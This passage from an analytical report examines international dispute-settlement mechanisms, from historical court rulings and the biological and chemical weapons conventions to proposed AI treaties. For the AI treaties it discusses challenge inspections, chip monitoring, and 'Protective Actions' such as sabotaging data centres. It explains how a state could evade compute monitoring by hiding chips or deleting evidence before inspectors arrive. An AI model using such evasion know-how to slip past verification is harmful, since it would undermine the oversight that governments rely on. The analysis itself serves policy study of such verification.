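Requiring three keys out of five makes both abuse and inaction much less likely than relying on one holder. Requiring all five almost rules out abuse but often prevents action, roughly as the veto does in the Security Council. These figures are valid only if the authorities fail independently. The real risks would be higher if several of them could be influenced at once by the same ideology, bribe or very powerful state.

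Deudney's historical example is the early United States. *The Philadelphian system* (1995) calls the country's structure "negarchy", a middle way between anarchy and hierarchy, and dates it from 1787 to 1861. The states shared a government without giving it full control over them, but the arrangement ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. In 1857 the Supreme Court had tried to settle the dispute over slavery in the western territories by ruling that Congress could not ban it there, but the ruling made the conflict worse.

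### Which dangers apply to courts and mediators?

| Mechanism | What it could do if captured | How a state could protect itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Mislead one side or leak its secrets | Refuse the terms or find another mediator |
| Inquiry | Blame the wrong state or spy on it | Limit access, or answer the findings publicly |
| Court with compulsory jurisdiction | Reward a false claim and give other states a pretext for sanctions | Defy the ruling at some cost, or leave after giving notice |
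| Body with its own forces | Coerce any state that resists | Fight back, if it still can |

Only the last row carries much danger of tyranny. A captured mediator can do real harm in one crisis, but governments can still turn to somebody else. Many states can already ignore the ICJ, which frustrates winning parties but also limits what a bad court could do.

Inspectors are a partial exception, because what they learn could help an attacker. Soviet leaders feared this when they considered the Baruch Plan, and the fear was plausible. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A standing body with inspectors from several rival countries would make such spying harder, though it would also have more people who could leak information.

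Requiring a state's consent to arbitration protects it only if it can safely refuse. In November 1938 Czechoslovakia and Hungary submitted their border dispute to the foreign ministers of Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy, who gave Hungary a strip of southern Czechoslovakia with about a million inhabitants. Both sides had formally accepted arbitration, but Germany had taken the Czechoslovak border defences a month earlier, so the government in Prague could hardly refuse. Better procedures would not have protected Czechoslovakia, because the arbitrators' power came from their armies.

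A court may also acquire more authority than its founders meant to give it. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gave rights directly to individuals and took precedence over national law, though the founding treaty plainly stated neither. The rulings took effect because national judges largely accepted them. The United States accused the WTO's Appellate Body of overreaching too, and stopped it from functioning. Courts with no forces to enforce their rulings can therefore expand their powers, but only as far as governments and national judges accept.

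Lopez-Claros and colleagues' proposal deserves more caution because its Executive Council would enforce judgments without a veto, leaving a state that thought a ruling was unjust much less room to resist. States can strengthen access and fact-finding without creating that kind of enforcement. A few rivals could sign a treaty that provides a mediator, an agreed investigator and a court they can leave after a year's notice, and this would not change who holds military power.

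### When law helps the wrong side

A mechanism can also be unjust without being tyrannical. Courts apply existing law, and existing borders and treaties often reflect past conquest. If people believe they have no legal remedy, they may turn to violence.

This happened in South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa governed under a League of Nations mandate and subjected to apartheid. Ethiopia and Liberia took South Africa to the ICJ in 1960. In July 1966 the judges split 7 to 7, and the president's casting vote decided that the two countries had no legal right to bring the claim. The independence movement SWAPO responded by announcing an armed struggle, and fighting began the next month. In 1971 the court advised that South Africa's presence was illegal, but Namibia did not become independent until 1990. The 1966 ruling removed one of the few peaceful ways to press the case, though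 the grievance already existed and SWAPO had already been preparing to fight.

A state can also go to court to gain time. In 1974 Spain planned to let the people of its colony in Western Sahara vote on their future. Morocco, which wanted the territory, persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion and to urge Spain to postpone the vote. In October 1975 the judges found no ties of Moroccan sovereignty that overrode the people's right to decide for themselves. King Hassan II announced the same day that 350,000 unarmed Moroccans would march into the territory. Spain soon withdrew, Morocco took most of the land, and the vote never took place.

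Delay can help the victim of aggression too. Angela Merkel said in 2022 that the 2014 Minsk agreement, meant to stop the fighting in eastern Ukraine, had been an attempt to give Ukraine time, which it had used to become stronger. Lawsuits also follow the general rule from Section 2 that waiting favours whichever side is gaining strength. But a state that occupies the disputed land also profits from it while the case continues. If it draws 0.04 of the prize a year and the case takes six years, it gains 0.24 even if it loses and then obeys the ruling. If it had to leave within six months, it would gain at most 0.02.

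Judges can therefore reduce the reward for delay by ordering a withdrawal early in the case. The ICJ did so within four months in the case over Nicaraguan troops entering a wetland that Costa Rica claimed. Such orders work only if states obey them. In March 2022 the court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia kept fighting.

A careful government might obey a dispute-settlement procedure while its opponent prepares an attack. To protect the victim while judges hear the case, a treaty could require both sides to freeze their forces under inspection, and release either side from the freeze if the other breaks it. The treaty should also state that going to court does not suspend a country's right to defend itself or stop its allies from sending help.

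## What would a mechanism for disputes over AI and biological weapons need?

During a freeze, inspectors can count tanks or watch railways, but they would find it much harder to check germs or software. A laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines uses much the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons, and computers used to answer customers' questions can also train a new AI model. States have been making accusations about biological weapons for decades, and the results give some idea of how a dispute over AI might go.

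### Accusations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Members negotiated for years over an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask it for an explanation, call a meeting of all members under Article V, or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate the alleged use of a biological weapon, but not a suspected secret programme.

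In 1980, the United States asked the Soviet Union about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to enter a nearby military laboratory. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role in 1992.

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used both formal procedures to accuse the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. In June it requested an Article V meeting, only the second in the convention's history, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The first, in 1997, had ended without consensus. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports that 89 member states heard from Russia, the United States and Ukraine that September in eight closed sessions, which ended without a resolution. Eight other states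 gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many backed the United States and Ukraine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*.

Russia then complained to the Security Council on 24 October. It proposed a commission to investigate and report by 30 November, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). The commission would have consisted of the Council's 15 members, including both the accuser and the accused. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained, BreakingNews.ie reported.

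The proposal fell short of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no state had a veto. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Council members did not find Russia's evidence convincing. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how the Council would treat a well-founded complaint. If nine members supported such a complaint against a permanent member, that member might still try to veto it. The Charter's abstention rule (Section 1) might not prevent this, since Russia and the United States both voted on this proposal.

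Russia's complaint also shows why an innocent state might want inspectors. Ukraine and the United States could deny the charge and explain what the laboratories did, but the convention had no trusted team that could visit and clear them. Russia could therefore keep repeating the accusation with few consequences.

### Inspections that states do not request

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A member that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer. The accuser can also ask the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council to clarify the matter. If doubts remain 60 days later, the accuser can ask for a special session of all members.

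A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The accused has no right to refuse, but it may shield unrelated secrets from the inspectors. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. An accused state would therefore need 31 votes to block an inspection, whereas under the biological convention Russia needed nine votes to start one.

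In the convention's first two decades, no member demanded a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but did not ask for an inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead.

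States may hesitate to request an inspection because a clean report could help the accused more than it reassures the accuser. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that a rival is cheating, and inspectors would find proof in half the cases of cheating. If they found nothing, the government should still think cheating 54 per cent likely, but its rival could claim to have been cleared. The accuser might also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and could face a demand for an inspection in return. Still, the power to inspect may deter some cheating even if nobody uses it.

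The OPCW had more success identifying who had used chemical weapons. After Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN inquiry into attacks in Syria, OPCW members voted by majority in 2018 to let the organization name those responsible. In 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The process took four years, but Russia could not stop it because no OPCW member has a veto.

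### Why progress in AI might provoke an attack

A dispute over AI could be more dangerous than either of these if one state expected a rival's lead to become permanent. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if the United States developed AI that outperformed people at most mental tasks well before other countries did. Some writers think this would let the United States dominate every rival, even nuclear-armed ones. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, because the United States would have to be nearly safe from retaliation. But a rival government that believed it was possible might attack while it still could, like the declining state in Section 2.

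The rival might also misjudge who controls the technology. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. So a company's announcement could alarm a foreign army even if the company had no military contract.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made doing so easy. They see two main reasons for rivals to doubt such a promise. The gains from breaking it might be much larger than any penalty. American intentions might also change, either because new leaders took office or because the same leaders found they could get away with more.

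A public promise would do little to remove these doubts. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Rivals also could not punish a broken promise if they had lost the power to do so by then, as in Fearon's gunslinger example.

Measures that made such an attack difficult or impossible would be more convincing. Patell and Guest call these "foreclosure guarantees". The paper's wider list of options includes writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, using hardware to keep AI systems from gaining certain abilities, and changing the rules for going to war.

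These measures don't have to be perfect, because rivals will be unsure about the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can make one country dominant, a 50 per cent chance that the United States is on course for such a lead, and a 60 per cent chance that it would use the lead to crush the rival. The rival then sees a 15 per cent risk of being crushed. If it counts being crushed as a loss of 100 and a successful preventive war as a loss of 10, waiting has an expected loss of 15, so it attacks. If the measures reassured the rival about American intentions enough to halve the 60 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 7.5, and it would wait. But if the rival were certain about the first two points, the same reassurance would only reduce the expected loss from 60 to 30, and it would still attack.

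A dispute-settlement mechanism could help by checking whether a state had limited its hardware as promised, though it could not check what a future president would want.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Great powers might also fight each other over somebody else's war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) describes three ways this could happen as AI improves. Great powers could back opposite sides and lose control of the escalation. Disinformation and changing alliances could damage great powers' trust in each other. Smaller wars could serve as testing grounds for military AI and speed up an arms race. Kempkey and colleagues point to the South China Sea; to Sudan, where six outside states are involved; and to India and Pakistan, which they say now have rival great-power backers for the first time.

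Their model of direct escalation multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the chance that attempts to calm the crisis fail. They assign no figures to the result. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 60 smaller wars in a year, 5 per cent draw in rival great powers, 2 per cent of those escalate, and governments defuse 95 per cent of the crises. The annual chance of a great-power war is then about 60 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.3 per cent. If AI left leaders less time to decide and they defused only 90 per cent, the risk would double.

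Dispute settlement could therefore prevent a great-power war even if the great powers never submitted their own quarrels to it. A mediator who ended a smaller war early would give it fewer chances to escalate. Kempkey and colleagues judge only whether AI raises or lowers a risk, not by how much, and they say that no smaller war led to a great-power war during the Cold War, though some came close.

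### A draft agreement with a dispute clause

The most detailed dispute procedure for AI is in a draft treaty from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Under the treaty, governments would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, until developers know how to make it safe. It would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some 2025 models had already passed. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored building.

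An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any new decision. A technical body would track chips and run inspections, but either country could veto its decisions.

Article XI sets out what happens when one member suspects another:

1. The accuser notifies the accused, the Council and the head of the technical body. Any member can do this, including a small state.
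2. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose five days because AI develops quickly, and suggest that even this may be too long.
3. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Council for help. The Council can share what it knows, ask the technical body for documents and closed expert sessions, or order a challenge inspection.
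4. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

Article XII defines Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state may take them on its own if it has "credible evidence" that anyone, member or not, is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It has to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat is gone. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

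Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind, but a government whose data centres had just been attacked might not keep that promise. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. They also argue that an open threat deters cheating better than an unspoken one.

The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes suggest a problem that Article XII does not address, which is that an attack can destroy equipment but leave no one with reliable knowledge of what remains. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and within weeks Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency's inspectors.

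### One accusation, step by step

Suppose both countries have joined, and China suspects an American military data centre of running a banned training job. The United States has declared the site, but the draft allows lighter monitoring at sensitive facilities, and Chinese analysts have noticed an unexplained rise in the site's electricity use.

| Time | Next step | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
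| Day 0 | China files its complaint | China may not want to reveal how it got the electricity figures |
| By 36 hours | The United States acknowledges it | It could miss the deadline |
| By day 5 | The United States says the computers are simulating weapons | The draft sets no standard for an adequate explanation |
| After day 5 | China asks for an inspection | The United States can block it, and the Council has no deadline |
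| Within 24 hours of approval | Inspectors enter | Both governments must accept the team, and operators may have deleted the evidence |
| No deadline | The Council decides whether there was a violation | The United States would have to vote against itself |
| At any point | China takes a Protective Action | China could block a Council finding that the attack was unjustified |

After five days, China might have only an explanation it did not believe. It could then drop the matter, impose sanctions or attack. The United States could foresee this and might move its chips or speed up its work, which would make China more suspicious.

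The procedure would work much better against a third country. If Washington and Beijing both approved an inspection at once, inspectors could be at the site about six days after the complaint. But according to the draft, these two countries are the centres of most advanced AI development, so the procedure would be weakest against the countries where inspections matter most. Baruch tried to remove the veto in 1946 because he foresaw this difficulty.

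Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, whereas their draft requires the whole Council to agree. Excluding the accused state from the vote would not be enough, because on a council of two the accuser would then decide alone. Enlarging the Council but keeping the consensus rule would only add more vetoes. To make inspections hard to block, the Council would need both neutral members and the chemical convention's voting rule.

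The draft could also make the accused state switch off the disputed computers until inspectors had reported. This would make waiting safer for the accuser, but it would also let a rival shut computers down with false complaints. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so if each one shut the same data centre for ten days, the centre could lose 200 days a year. A smaller cap on inspections of any one site would reduce this danger.

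### A model from nuclear power

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a three-part system for regulating AI without halting its development. Governments would first regulate their own companies. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common safeguards and monitor whether states applied them. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only states that met those safeguards import the most advanced AI chips.

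| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt work towards superintelligence | Make advanced AI development safe and known to governments |
| Fact-finding | A technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | An international agency that monitors safeguards |
| Main pressure on a violator | Sanctions, loss of hardware, or force | Loss of access to advanced chips |
| How it would begin | With US-China confidence-building | With national rules and cooperation among allies |

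Exporters can stop selling chips much more easily than a council can order an attack, and with less risk of starting a war. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. But the threat of a cutoff works mainly on countries that need to import chips. It gives other states little leverage over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it weakens as China builds its own chip industry. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

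### Can inspectors keep up?

Software is easy to copy and delete, so a visit to a data centre may reveal little. In the earlier example, the suspicious government put the chance of a violation at 70 per cent. If inspectors would detect only one violation in five, a clean report would lower that estimate to 65 per cent.

Both proposals therefore concentrate on chips, which are scarce, bulky in large numbers and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could measure a building's power use, heat and network traffic, or rerun a sample of its declared jobs to check that the results match. Connecting chips with slow cables would let the chips run existing models but make training new ones impractical. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that remote monitoring is not yet secure enough, so inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

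It is harder to tell what a finished model is doing. The draft assumes that the models of August 2025 were not clearly capable of advancing AI research much on their own. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so inspectors would also have to look for banned research among ordinary uses, which would be much more intrusive.

AI development may also move faster than any panel can. How quickly a cheat could reach the draft's limit depends on how many chips it can hide. These figures assume H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed.

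| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks |
| 16 | 5 years |

A state with 10,000 hidden chips could pass the limit within the five days it has to answer a complaint. Passing the limit would not in itself produce superintelligence, and a job a thousand times larger would take the same chips eight years. Chip controls would therefore give a panel much more time than quicker hearings would. But better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After three years at that rate, the 16 chips could do in about ten weeks what would now take them five years. This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing.

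### Why would the leader join?

The leading state has the most to lose from an agreement like this. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would require the United States to give up its lead, but argue that superintelligence nobody can control would threaten even the country that built it. They also estimate that the lead is short, since a company in China might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. Patell and Guest would add that the leader has a selfish reason to reassure others, because even a war it won against a major power would do it great harm.

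These replies may not persuade a government that thinks it can control its own AI and make its lead permanent within six months. Belfield's system would require less of the leader, but would also protect it less from a rival acting out of fear. The leader is probably more willing to join before it is confident of winning, as with the other new weapons discussed in Section 6. It might also accept narrower duties first, such as reporting accidents or giving notice of large training runs. Scher and colleagues include such notice among the early steps towards their full agreement.

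### What governments have agreed so far

UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control, have gone on for 13 years. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start working out rules and to finish by 2028. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding.

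The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision to hold more talks a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of more delay (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The talks take place under a convention with 128 members, any of which can block a decision. The same convention produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which has no dispute procedure (Section 6), so new rules on autonomous weapons could easily lack one too.

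The United States and China have moved faster on a more modest measure, a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. They agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). By September, negotiators had proposed a notification system for incidents that threatened national security, despite the mistrust described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). At a summit in Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

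The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese government called them "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for replying to a message. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the wider AI dialogue had begun, but this does not establish that the incident channel is open.

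If it works, the channel could help most when both governments want to prevent a misunderstanding, for example after an AI system accidentally breaks into a foreign network. In the case of the suspicious data centre, China could use it to complain on day 0, and the United States could reply. If China did not believe the reply, the channel would not provide an investigator to check it.
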